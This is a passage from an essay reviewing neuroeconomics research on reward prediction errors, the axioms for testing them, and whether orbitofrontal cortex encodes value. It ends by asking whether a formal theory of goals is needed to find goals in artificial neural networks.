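The two extremes are easy to work out. With a learning rate close to 0, the prediction hardly moves, so the error is the reward minus a constant. With a learning rate of 1, the prediction is always the previous reward, so the error is $r_t-r_{t-1}$. If rewards on different trials are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the two series of errors have variances $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$ and a covariance of $\sigma^2$. Their correlation is therefore

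$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.7.$$

Any other pair of learning rates agrees better than this. Wilson and Niv confirmed that the choice of learning rate makes little difference, using scans of 16 people who chose between pictures that paid fixed or risky amounts. For most participants, the best and worst learning rates explained activity in the nucleus accumbens about equally well.

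This makes it easier to find where in the brain learning signals occur, but harder to tell what the signals are. At a learning rate close to 0, the "prediction error" is just the reward, so a region that responds to reward and predicts nothing will also correlate at 0.7 or more with the prediction error. The table of button presses shows the same thing on a small scale, since every coin comes with a positive error and every missing coin with a negative one.

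In a second experiment, 16 people chose between four options whose payoffs drifted over time. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated significantly with prediction errors when the model's learning rate was low, and with value when it was high. A researcher could therefore have described the same activity as either signal, depending on the learning rate. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, a 2021 response, argues that model fitting does matter in computational psychiatry, the use of such models to study mental illness.

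Researchers who search with a variable taken from a theory will find any signal that correlates with it, whether or not the brain computes that variable. Reward correlates with prediction error, policy with action value, and salience with subjective value as long as all the outcomes are good. Anyone who trains a probe on a language model runs the same risk. A better fit does not remove this risk, because rival explanations often fit nearly as well. Researchers have to create conditions in which these explanations predict different results, or, as Wilson and Niv suggest, test the parts of the variable separately. For example, a true prediction-error signal should rise with the reward received and fall with the reward expected.

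By this standard, the 2003 result with late juice is better evidence than many of the model-based results that followed, even though the study was small. The amount of juice was the same whether it came on time or late, so a pure reward signal would not have differed. Surprise alone can't explain the result either, because late juice and missing juice are both surprising, but the signal in the putamen rose for late juice and fell for missing juice. The comparison also needed no learning rate, and later experimenters went further with tests that need no fitted model.

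## Can the theories be tested without assuming them?

In a model-based search, the researcher assumes a scale of reward and a learning rule before looking at brain activity. If the activity doesn't fit, either assumption could be wrong. Wilson and Niv also showed that the activity often fits even when the assumed learning rate is wrong. A better test would look for a result that every version of the theory rules out. Some economists doubted that brain data could test their theories at all.

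### Economics without brains

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argued that brain data can neither support nor refute an economic theory. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, divide their case into two arguments. The first is that economists designed their models to explain choices, so the models make no predictions about anything else. The second is that data on choices can decide between models that predict different choices, and an economist has no reason to care which of two models is right if both predict the same choices.

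The two fields also use the same words for different things. To economists, risk aversion is a pattern of preferences among gambles over wealth, whereas neuroscientists connect it with fear and the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe. Econlib (2006) compares this to claiming that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers, but also criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for taking the point too far. They objected to using brain data as evidence against a model of choice, but passages quoted by Noahpinion (2015) show that they had no objection to economists borrowing ideas from psychology.

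Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position in between. Ignoring unobserved influences, let $x$ be the conditions a person faces, such as prices and income, let $z=Z(x)$ be the brain activity they produce, and let $y=Y(z,x)$ be the resulting choice. Neuroeconomists want to know $Z$ and $Y$. Most economists only want to know how $x$ affects $y$, which they can study directly. Brain activity may predict choices very well and still be useless to them, just as, in Bernheim's example, seeing a shopper grab a carton of milk predicts that the shopper will buy milk.

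He still sees possible uses for neural data. People with a workplace retirement plan may save more because of the plan, or because savers look for jobs that offer one. If neuroscientists found a neural marker of patience, economists could use it to tell these explanations apart. Brain responses might also show what people would choose when no choice data exist, for example before a new product goes on sale.

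Gul and Pesendorfer were right that brain data can't test economic theory as most economists use it. But brain data can test the neuroeconomists' stronger claim, that the brain itself computes value, if that claim is precise enough.

### Three conditions for a prediction error

In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, Caplin and Dean (2008) stated the dopamine hypothesis the way economists state theories of choice. Afriat had worked out which shopping records fit some utility function, without assuming a particular one. They similarly worked out which records of dopamine release fit some reward prediction error, without assuming what a person finds rewarding or expects to get.

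They set out the definitions in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007). A person holds a lottery $p$ and then receives one of its prizes, $z$. Write $d(z,p)$ for the size of the signal at that moment. The signal is a reward prediction error if we can find a reward $r$ for every prize and every lottery, and a function $E$, such that

$$d(z,p)=E\big(r(z),\,r(p)\big).$$

$E$ has to rise with the reward received, $r(z)$, and fall with the reward predicted, $r(p)$. It also has to take the same value whenever the two are equal, because a fully expected prize produces no error. Any signal of this kind meets three conditions, whatever the rewards are:

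- Coherent prizes: if $d(z,p)>d(w,p)$, then $d(z,q)>d(w,q)$. If prize $z$ produces a larger signal than prize $w$ after one lottery, it does so after every lottery that offers both.
- Coherent lotteries: if $d(z,p)>d(z,q)$, then $d(w,p)>d(w,q)$. If a prize produces a larger signal after lottery $p$ than after lottery $q$, so does any other prize that both lotteries offer.
- No surprise: $d(z,e_z)=d(w,e_w)$, where $e_z$ is a lottery that is certain to pay $z$. All fully expected prizes produce the same signal.

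After lottery $p$, the predicted reward is the same whichever prize arrives, so a larger signal for $z$ than for $w$ must mean that $r(z)$ is greater than $r(w)$. Those rewards don't depend on the lottery, so $z$ must also produce the larger signal after lottery $q$, as the coherent prizes condition requires.

Suppose two lotteries each end in either winning 5 dollars or losing 5 dollars, with a 25 per cent chance of winning in one and a 75 per cent chance in the other. The table shows three invented signals, with their responses to a guaranteed win and a guaranteed loss in the last two columns.

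| Signal | Win at 25% | Loss at 25% | Win at 75% | Loss at 75% | Certain win | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Surprise, good or bad | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward alone | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The numbers in the top row meet all three conditions. They fit a reward of 5 for winning and 0 for losing, predicted rewards of 1 and 3 for the two lotteries, and a signal equal to 4 plus the error. The predicted rewards are lower than the true averages of 1.25 and 3.75, but the conditions allow predictions that are too low.

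The surprise signal refutes the hypothesis. Winning produces the larger response after the 25 per cent lottery, which would make winning more rewarding than losing, but losing produces the larger response after the 75 per cent lottery, which would make losing more rewarding. No reward scale can satisfy both, whatever we assume about the person's beliefs. A signal of reward alone meets both coherence conditions but fails the no-surprise condition, because a certain win and a certain loss produce different responses. In a regression, this signal could easily have been mistaken for a prediction error, because the two are closely correlated.

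Caplin and Dean proved that the three conditions are also sufficient when there are only two prizes. Any signal that meets them fits some reward prediction error, so there is nothing further to test. With three prizes, a signal can meet the coherence conditions and still rank the lotteries in a contradictory loop. Suppose lottery $p$ offers prizes A and B, $q$ offers B and C, and $s$ offers C and A. If B produces a larger signal after $p$ than after $q$, then $q$ has the higher predicted reward. Comparing the signals for C could likewise put $s$ above $q$, and comparing those for A could put $p$ above $s$. The coherence conditions don't rule out this loop, because no two of the lotteries share more than one prize. Caplin and Dean therefore added two technical continuity conditions for larger sets of prizes.

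### The region that failed

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) describes an fMRI experiment that Caplin and Dean ran with Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge. Fourteen people took part, and the researchers excluded two for moving too much. Each participant received a $35 fee and a starting balance of $100, then won or lost $5 on every trial. There were five lotteries, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of winning. On each trial, the participant chose between one of these lotteries and a decoy, and then saw the outcome. There were 256 trials in the scanner. The five lotteries gave eight combinations of lottery and prize, because the 0 and 100 per cent lotteries each had only one possible outcome.

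The researchers estimated the average response of the nucleus accumbens to each combination without using a learning model or learning rate. The responses met all three conditions. They also implied sensible rewards and predictions, which the conditions do not guarantee.

In *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) reported that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no form of reward prediction error can account for it. Further analysis suggested that the anterior insula encodes something like the salience of an outcome, which Bartra and colleagues later suspected too.

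The failure is more informative than the passes because noisy data can contradict the no-surprise condition but cannot prove it. A small difference between a certain win and a certain loss may go undetected, especially with twelve people. The nucleus accumbens analysis also pooled everyone's data as if from one person, so it can't show that each participant's activity met the conditions. Caplin adds that the response may combine two signals that differ in timing and size. fMRI is poorly suited to separating them. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied the same conditions to magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing than fMRI offers.

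A signal could meet all the conditions without measuring reward. If we subtract every number in the top row of the table from 10, the new signal still meets them, but it ranks losing as more rewarding than winning. If wins were always green and losses always red, a signal of errors about the colour of the screen would meet them too. Caplin asks whether the recovered numbers are rewards and beliefs in the usual sense, and suggests comparing them with behaviour. He and Dean had already defined such a comparison, which requires that the lottery a person chooses from any set be the one with the highest $r$. This would rule out the reversed signal for someone who prefers winning.

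The conditions also determine only the order of rewards. If a set of rewards fits the data, so does any other set in the same order, with $E$ adjusted to match. So a signal that rises twice as much for one prize as for another doesn't show that the error was twice as large. Bayer and Glimcher could relate firing to the size of an error only because they measured reward by the amount of water. Caplin and Dean point out that comparing the sizes of errors requires stronger assumptions, which researchers had often made without testing.

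### The slope of a utility curve

Choices between gambles can supply the missing information about size, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used such choices to measure how two monkeys valued different amounts of juice. They set the utility of 0.1 millilitres at 0 and of 1.2 millilitres at 1, then offered a choice between a safe amount and a gamble with an even chance of either 0.1 or 1.2 millilitres. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between the gamble and a safe 0.76 millilitres, so that amount had a utility of one half. They then used 0.76 millilitres as a prize in new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of one quarter and three quarters, and repeated the process until they had a utility curve.

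In both monkeys the curve was shallow for small amounts, steep in the middle and shallow again for large amounts. It also predicted how the monkeys valued 12 gambles that had not been used to construct it. The slope of the curve is the marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more juice.

Stauffer and colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons in a task without choices. A cue announced an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 millilitres, between 0.5 and 0.8, or between 0.9 and 1.2. The larger amount was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average, so if the neurons measured errors in millilitres, they should have responded equally to all three larger amounts. If they measured errors in utility, they should have responded most to 0.8 millilitres, where the utility curve was steepest. The response to 0.8 was the strongest, with an effect size of 1.4, compared with 0.7 and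 0.6 for the other two.

A weakness of this comparison is that the middle gamble had the same average as the whole session, so the neurons might have responded differently to its outcomes for that reason. In another experiment that avoided this problem, Stauffer and colleagues gave the monkeys up to 12 different amounts of juice without warning and recorded from 37 more neurons. The responses closely followed each monkey's utility curve and did not differ significantly from it. The researchers had derived the curves from the monkeys' choices alone, so the curves could not have been fitted to the firing.

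Learning theory doesn't specify how to measure the reward $r$, and for these monkeys, utility was a better measure than the amount of juice. The evidence covers only positive errors, though. Across all the neurons, responses to the smaller amounts did not follow marginal utility, perhaps because of the low resting rate that Bayer and Glimcher had noted.

### Equal firing for equal preference

Stauffer and colleagues used a probability of one half for the gambles behind their main curves, so they did not test how neurons combine amounts with different probabilities. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) varied both amount and probability in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*. Under this axiom, if a monkey ranks B between A and C, there is some probability of A at which it likes a gamble between A and C exactly as much as B. This probability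 is called the indifference point. A neuron that encodes subjective value should fire equally for B and for the gamble at that point.

Grabenhorst and colleagues showed two male macaques a cue for the probability of juice and then a cue for the amount, in a task without choices. Of 156 amygdala neurons, 27 coded probability, 39 coded amount and only 10 coded both. The researchers compared the average response of the probability neurons to a gamble with that of the amount neurons to a safe reward. The response to the gamble was lower when the monkey preferred the safe reward, higher when it preferred the gamble, and not significantly different when it was indifferent. The responses matched the monkeys' preferences less well when the researchers swapped the safe rewards between the two animals, which suggests that the neurons reflected each monkey's own preferences.

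The second experiment tested single neurons during choices, using 233 earlier recordings from the same monkeys. At the first cue, 28 neurons coded both probability and amount. For each, the researchers fitted a straight line to the neuron's responses to different probabilities and found the probability at which the line matched its response to the alternative. This gave a neuronal indifference point to compare with the monkey's own. The two correlated significantly across sets of options in 16 of the 28 neurons. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by only 0.008 on average over 170 comparisons, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so individual matches were loose even though the errors had no consistent direction.

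An amygdala neuron whose firing rises smoothly with both probability and amount will usually pass the continuity test, because at some probability its response to a gamble will equal its response to a middling reward. Grabenhorst and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the match between the neurons' responses and the monkeys' choices. That match is evidence, but the correlations alone don't separate subjective value from a plain product of amount and probability. When the middling reward improves, the monkey needs a higher chance of winning to be indifferent, and a neuron that computes the plain product would also need a higher chance of winning to respond equally to both options.

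Expected utility theory's main rivals also assume the continuity axiom. Prospect theory, for example, keeps continuity but drops the independence axiom in its original form. In prospect theory, people give some probabilities too much or too little weight, which can explain choices like those in Allais's example. Prospect theory described one monkey's choices better, while expected utility theory described the other's slightly better. The recordings therefore support a single scale of value but don't show which theory describes how the brain calculates it.

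None of these tests shows whether the animal uses the signal. In Bernheim's notation, they test $Z$, how brain activity depends on what the animal faces, but not whether that activity enters $Y$ and affects the choice. A neuron could meet every condition and still, like the shopper's hand reaching for milk, have no influence on the decision. Grabenhorst and colleagues found 55 amygdala neurons that signalled the monkey's coming choice, many of which had first signalled the amounts on offer. We would expect this order if the neurons help turn values into choices, but they could also be receiving the result from elsewhere.

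Experimenters have to change neural activity to find out whether behavior depends on it, as Steinberg and colleagues did when they stimulated dopamine neurons in rats. For the amygdala, Grabenhorst and colleagues cite evidence that damage alters economic decisions in monkeys and people. But damage removes the neurons for probability, amount and choice all at once, so it can't show which of these neurons the decisions depended on.

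## Is it really value that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes?

The usual account is that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent how much goods are worth so that an animal can choose between them. The juice experiments gave good evidence that the firing of some neurons follows subjective value. There are further questions about whether these neurons place different goods on a single scale, the common currency, whether animals choose by comparing goods on that scale, and whether making this comparison is the region's main function.

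Hayden and Niv accept that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex correlates with value but doubt that it encodes value. They argue that the brain can work out values when it has to, but usually chooses in some other way. They give the example of someone who spends so long deciding which brand of tuna is the best value for money that the time is worth more than the possible saving. If people routinely compared everything on one scale, they would easily see that the search was not worth the time.

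### What would count as a value signal

Hayden and Niv hold that an option's value on the common scale must be a number the option has by itself, not only in comparison with the other options.

A neuron's firing can correlate with value by accident. Suppose a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three foods, for reasons unrelated to preference. The three rates can fall in six orders, and two of these look like a value code, one rising with preference and the other falling. A third of such neurons would therefore seem to track value, and they would include both types, as real neurons do. This objection is serious for experiments with few options but much weaker for the juice experiments, where firing followed many different amounts.

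Attention and action also correlate with value, as the dispute about parietal neurons showed. Action is less likely to explain firing in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, because that firing does not depend on which way the animal moves. Attention is harder to exclude, because an animal can attend to something without looking at it.

Hayden and Niv also suspect that many of the neurons signal relative preference. They cite neurons that signal the difference in value between two options, like many of those Setogawa and colleagues recorded. A difference is the result of a comparison, so these neurons don't show where the brain got the two values it compared. But some neurons in the juice experiments responded to a given amount of one juice in the same way whatever the alternative was, which neurons signaling relative preference would not do.

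Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is about measurement. Even if some neurons tracked preference perfectly, an experimenter would need a case where value and preference differ to show that the neurons encode value and not just preference. But preference is the only measure of value, so no such case can be identified. They call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

They do suggest one way to separate the two. Experimenters can make people prefer an item just by directing attention to it. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the preference, which Hayden and Niv count against the value account. This seems to be evidence against it only if value is something more than preference. If subjective value means what choices reveal, the item has become more valuable to the person, and the activity of a neuron that encodes value should change too.

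Under the economists' definition, however, value explains nothing if an analyst may account for any choice by supposing that values had just changed. The idea avoids this circularity because values have to be consistent across choices. For example, the exchange rates between three juices have to agree with one another, and a monkey's choices could show that they do not.

Hayden and Niv propose a test of the neurons based on the same idea. A monkey would see two pictures together, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, in a combination it has never seen before. If the neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 millilitres. There would be no reason to expect this of neurons that encode the identity of pictures. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

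A neuron that measured the volume of juice would also pass, so the test would be more convincing with two juices. If one drop of A is worth three of B, a value neuron should respond to a new bundle of one drop of each as it does to four drops of B, while a volume neuron would treat the bundle as two drops. The experimenter would have to check that the monkey is indifferent between the bundle and four drops of B, since the two juices might be worth more or less together than apart.

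In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) offered monkeys bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, they tired of one faster than the other, and their choices shifted. Orbitofrontal responses shifted too, in line with the choices. A fixed code for the identity of the rewards would not have changed, so this result supports the value account. It does not separate value from preference, because satiety lowers both.

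### A chooser without values

An animal could also choose well without knowing what its options are worth. Hayden and Niv give the example of an agent with four actions that uses the actor-critic model, in which the actor raises an action's weight after a positive prediction error and lowers it after a negative one.

While the agent chooses at random, it gets 2.25 drops on average. The table shows the error each action produces if the critic has learned this average, the error once the agent always gets 3 drops, and Hayden and Niv's examples of the actor's weights.

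| Action | Drops | Error when choosing at random | Error when expecting 3 drops | Weight during learning | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1.25 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third and fourth actions are equally good, but by chance the agent tries one of them more often at first. That action gains more weight, so the agent chooses it even more. Once the agent expects 3 drops and gets them, no errors remain to correct the imbalance.

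A neuron that followed these weights could easily be mistaken for a value neuron. Across the four actions, the weights correlate with the drops of juice at 0.67 during learning and 0.52 at the end. The critic does store a value, but it is one number for the whole situation and does not indicate which action the agent should take.

If the two best actions were removed, an agent that had learned values would immediately choose the second action over the first, while this agent would have no preference.

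Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that resembles this test. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When choosing between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing option, they tended to choose the punishing one, even though it lost money on average and the other won money. They had learned to choose it over its original partner, and seem to have carried that policy over to the new pairing. But people who compare values could make the same choice if they judged each option against the range of outcomes in its original pair, because the better punishing option would then have the higher value.

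The four-action agent's task is easy because its options never change. A monkey in a juice experiment faces new combinations of amounts, and any policy that handles them has to weigh amount against type of juice somehow. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 20 artificial neural networks to choose between goods that varied in quantity and probability. All 20 developed units whose activity tracked the value of one offer, the value of the chosen offer or the choice itself, much like the neurons in monkeys. The networks stored the relative value of the goods in their input connections, and could also handle offers that were not in their training.

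This suggests that a system that must choose flexibly will tend to develop something like values. But the researchers also trained every network to predict its future reward, so a network that learned only a policy would be a fairer test.

### Comparing like with like

Someone can also weigh several features of two options without first working out what either is worth. Perkins and Rich (2025) tested this in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* by giving each feature its own place on a screen. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. For each drink, one coloured bar showed its sweetness and another its probability, at one of five levels.

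Suppose the first drink has sweetness 4 and probability 2, the second has sweetness 2 and probability 5, and the monkey gives both features equal weight. It could add up each drink's levels and compare the totals, 6 and 7. Or it could compare sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, and then add the differences. Writing $s$ for sweetness and $p$ for probability,

$$(s_2+p_2)-(s_1+p_1)=(s_2-s_1)+(p_2-p_1)=-2+3=1.$$

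The second drink wins by 1 under either method, so we can't tell from the choice which method produced it. The methods agree because the features are added together. Expected utility theory instead multiplies probability by the drink's worth, but the additive rule fitted both monkeys' choices better.

A taller bar meant more sweetness or probability in some colours and less in others. When the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too, the monkeys more often failed to choose a drink that was better in both respects. When the rules differed only between the sweetness and probability bars of the same drink, the monkeys were no less accurate. We would expect this pattern if they were comparing sweetness with sweetness.

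Perkins and Rich recorded from 322 orbitofrontal neurons. At any moment, only about 10 per cent encoded both features of the chosen drink in the same direction, as a neuron encoding the drink's total value should. Almost none did so for the rejected drink. Between 20 and 30 per cent encoded a single feature.

The comparison appeared when they took account of where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after its gaze landed on a bar, neurons tended to fire more if that bar showed a better level and less if the other drink's matching bar did. In the example, a neuron that weighted the two bars equally would signal $4-2=2$ while the monkey looked at the first drink's sweetness, and $2-4=-2$ while it looked at the second drink's. The more strongly the fixated bar excited a neuron, the more the matching bar tended to inhibit it, with a correlation of −0.47 for sweetness and −0.86 for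 probability. No more than about 10 per cent of neurons encoded either bar significantly at any one time.

*Compare first, evaluate later* (Hayden, 2025) presents this as a reversal of the standard theory, in which the brain evaluates each option before comparing them. But the monkeys in this experiment still had to trade a loss of two levels of sweetness against a gain of three levels of probability. Hayden says the step that settles the choice has not yet been identified. That step needs a common scale for the differences unless the monkeys decided by the more important feature alone, which their choices do not suggest. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on where and when the brain uses a common currency than on whether it has one.

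The display also made it easy to compare individual bars. Perkins and Rich acknowledge that choices between options with no features in common may require overall values, and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is so far a better candidate than the orbitofrontal cortex for comparing those values.

### Same value, different reward

If orbitofrontal activity reflected only value, two rewards that a person likes equally should produce the same activity. *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (Witkowski, Henein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 hungry people each received two food odours, such as orange and popcorn, that they found about equally pleasant. The participants learned which abstract symbols predicted which odour, and the researchers used fMRI to record the pattern of activity that each expected odour produced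 in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

Later, the participants played a game in which they chose between planets that offered one odour or the other. Two symbols appeared before each choice. When both symbols predicted the same odour, people more often chose a planet that offered it, and the pattern for that odour appeared in the orbitofrontal cortex. When the symbols predicted different odours, the pattern was closer to that of the odour the person then chose (one-sided p = 0.009).

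Differences in how much people liked the odours did not explain the patterns, so the region must carry information about which reward to expect. The link with choice is less secure. When the researchers selected each person's voxels using only the other participants' data, the link weakened to p = 0.054, although a version of the analysis that controlled for the symbols' appearance gave p = 0.038. Value also mattered in this experiment, because people leaned towards the odour they found more pleasant when the symbols conflicted.

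Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, propose a broader theory in which the region represents task states, meaning an animal's position in the structure of a task, including features it has to infer. Suppose a rat has learned that the left of two levers brings food, and the experimenter switches the food to the right one. If the rat only stores values, it has to relearn them after every switch, but if it recognises "switched" as a separate state, it can keep both lessons and use whichever applies.

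Zhou and colleagues describe an imaging study in which people saw a face and a house in the same picture and judged whether one of them was young or old. Whenever the age changed, they had to switch to judging the other. The right response therefore depended on earlier trials as well as on the picture, which gave the task 16 states. Researchers could identify the current state from orbitofrontal activity more often than the 1 time in 16 expected from guessing.

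In an experiment with rats, two sequences of odours had the same odours and rewards in their middle section. Orbitofrontal neurons still responded differently there depending on the sequence, which they could not have done if they encoded only value or only the current odour.

These recordings show that the region represents more than value, but they don't show that it lacks a value signal. In another of the rat experiments, current value was prominent in the neural activity, and the researchers could separate it from the rat's position in the sequence. The theory is also hard to refute with recordings, because the reward an animal expects is part of the task's structure. Its more specific predictions are about what an animal can still do when the region is inactive.

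### Choosing without the orbitofrontal cortex

Zhou and colleagues report that silencing a rat's orbitofrontal cortex often leaves its choices intact, though it should impair them if rats choose by using values encoded there. They trained rats to choose between different kinds and amounts of food pellets, in a version of the monkeys' juice task, and then silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex with light. The rats' exchange rates between pellets stayed the same, their choices were as consistent as before, and their preferences remained transitive.

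Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, got the same result when they silenced the medial orbitofrontal cortex. The silencing did work, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on this area.

Silencing did matter when the rats had something new to work out. Normally, if rats had eaten their fill of one kind of pellet beforehand, their choices changed in a way that depended on which kind they preferred. Silencing the lateral part removed that dependence. It also slowed rats down when they had to form a preference between two familiar pellets they had never been offered together.

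A supporter of the value account could explain both results by supposing that long practice had left the rats with a stored policy for familiar pairs, so they needed the orbitofrontal cortex only to calculate a new value. This is close to Hayden and Niv's own view that the brain computes values when it has to. But this explanation doesn't account for a third result. Rats learned that one neutral signal followed another before either was linked to food. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during that stage prevented them from using the connection later, when one of the signals had come to predict food. There was no reward to evaluate during that stage, so the region must do something besides calculate value.

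Other experiments contradict the finding that rats can choose between familiar goods without the orbitofrontal cortex. Gore and colleagues describe the results of lesions and silencing as conflicting. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the lateral orbital area in mice choosing between juices. The exchange rates between the juices became erratic, and the mice's choices became much more variable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that animals with less experience of a task depend on the region more. This is plausible, but the experiments also differ in species and method.

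In 2011 Camille, Kable and colleagues tested whether the choices of human patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out circular preferences. The patients violated it more often than people without such damage, so no single utility function could account for all of their choices. The damage may have destroyed a scale of value, or it may have left the scale intact and made the comparisons noisier, which would also produce violations.

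### Adding spikes

Stimulation can separate those two possibilities better than damage can, because the experimenter controls its timing and strength. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, compared very weak currents with the stronger ones their laboratory had used in a study published in 2020. In both studies, monkeys saw an offer of one juice and then another, and the researchers passed a current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers.

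The value account predicts that a moderate current will bias the monkey's choices toward whichever juice has the wider range of values in that session. Offer value neurons adapt to this range, so one extra spike stands for more value when the range is wide. Suppose that each neuron's firing can rise by 20 spikes per second, and that offers of juice A run from 0 to 6 in value and offers of juice B from 0 to 3. If the current adds 2 spikes per second to every neuron, A appears to gain $2\times6/20=0.6$ and B only $2\times3/20=0.3$, so the monkey should choose A more often.

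The monkeys' choices shifted in this way at 50 microamperes (µA). Current also had other effects, which depended on its strength.

| Current | Shift towards the juice with the wider range | Shift away from the offer on the screen | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | No | Little or none | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 µA | Weaker | Small | No |
| 50 µA | Strongest | Larger | No |
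| 125 µA | No | Largest | Yes, during the second offer |

The shift towards the juice with the wider range of offers is the best causal evidence for the value account. Confusion or a general loss of interest would not favour whichever juice had the wider range in that session. The result shows that monkeys' choices depend on how much these neurons fire, but not that the neurons encode value in a common currency. The same extra spikes would produce the same shift if the A neurons encoded only the amount of juice A, relative to the range of amounts on offer, and a later stage converted amounts into value.

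The timing of this effect on choices is evidence about where the brain compares the offers. A monkey can compare them only once it has seen the second, and stimulation made choices more variable only when it was applied during the second offer. At 125 µA, the current could have spread to nerve fibres outside the region, but that is much less likely at 5 to 15 µA, and Ballesta and colleagues found the same effect in 42 sessions with these weak currents. In 49 sessions with weak current during the first offer, choices did not become more variable. The monkeys also did not respond more slowly or make more errors. Unlike mice in which Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the region, they did not fall back on repeating their last choice or favouring one side.

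Oddly, the effect disappears at 25 and 50 µA. Ballesta and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that the weakest currents mainly activate inhibitory neurons, disrupting the balance needed for comparison, while stronger currents excite both inhibitory and excitatory neurons. Their conclusion that the region helps compare offers agrees with Perkins and Rich's findings, but the two groups disagree about whether it compares whole values or single features.

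### Choosing or learning

An animal can use a value to choose between options or to learn from a prediction error. Most choice tasks don't separate these two uses, because the animal chooses between the same options it is learning about.

In a 2022 study of rats, Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody separated the use of value in learning from its use in choice. A rat first chose one of two ports. Its choice made one of two further ports more likely to become available, and the available port sometimes gave water. The rat therefore had to learn the values of the second pair of ports but choose between the first pair. Orbitofrontal neurons mainly tracked the value of the port where the rat was about to find out whether it would get water, and tracked the values of the options it was choosing between much more weakly. Silencing the region also affected behaviour in ways that fitted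 impaired learning better than impaired choice. They concluded that the value signals in this region drive learning and do not directly drive choice.

This seems to contradict the stimulation experiments, but the tasks differed. Ballesta's monkeys saw the type and amount of juice on the screen in every trial, so they had to compare offers but had little left to learn. Miller's rats had no cue to how likely water was, so they had to keep updating their estimate from experience. The orbitofrontal cortex could help with comparison in the first task and with learning in the second, or it could work differently in monkeys and rats. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to give monkeys the rats' task and stimulate the orbitofrontal cortex separately at the choice and at the outcome.

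## Would these signals have been found without formal theory?

Both sides in the dispute over the orbitofrontal cortex describe what they are looking for in terms from economics or reinforcement learning. It is tempting to conclude that nobody could have found value signals without those theories, and that nobody will find goals inside an artificial neural network without a similar theory of goals. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

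1. Neuroscientists found value signals because formal theories had already defined what a value signal would have to do.
2. Goals in a trained network are no easier to recognise than values in a brain.
3. Researchers therefore need a formal theory of goals before they can find goals in a network.

The conclusion that we need a theory of goals to find goals in neural networks follows only if neuroscientists could not have found value signals without formal theory. If theory just made their search quicker, a theory of goals would be useful but not necessary. A formal theory here means a mathematical account that defines a variable precisely enough to specify what a signal for it must do. The loose idea that animals repeat whatever brings reward would not qualify.

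### Who thinks theory should come first

This argument is a reconstruction. The alignment researcher Luke Muehlhauser came close to its subject in 2011, in several long posts about neuroeconomics on the online forum LessWrong. In *A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation* (2011), he hoped that studying how the brain produces wanting would help with "Friendly AI", meaning AI that acts on human values. In *Do Humans Want Things*, he asked how people could tell an AI what world they want if they have no real desires. A paper on machine ethics that he co-wrote uses neuroeconomics as evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify. In each case he wanted to learn about human goals so that people could give them to a machine, not to work out how to find the goals a machine already has.

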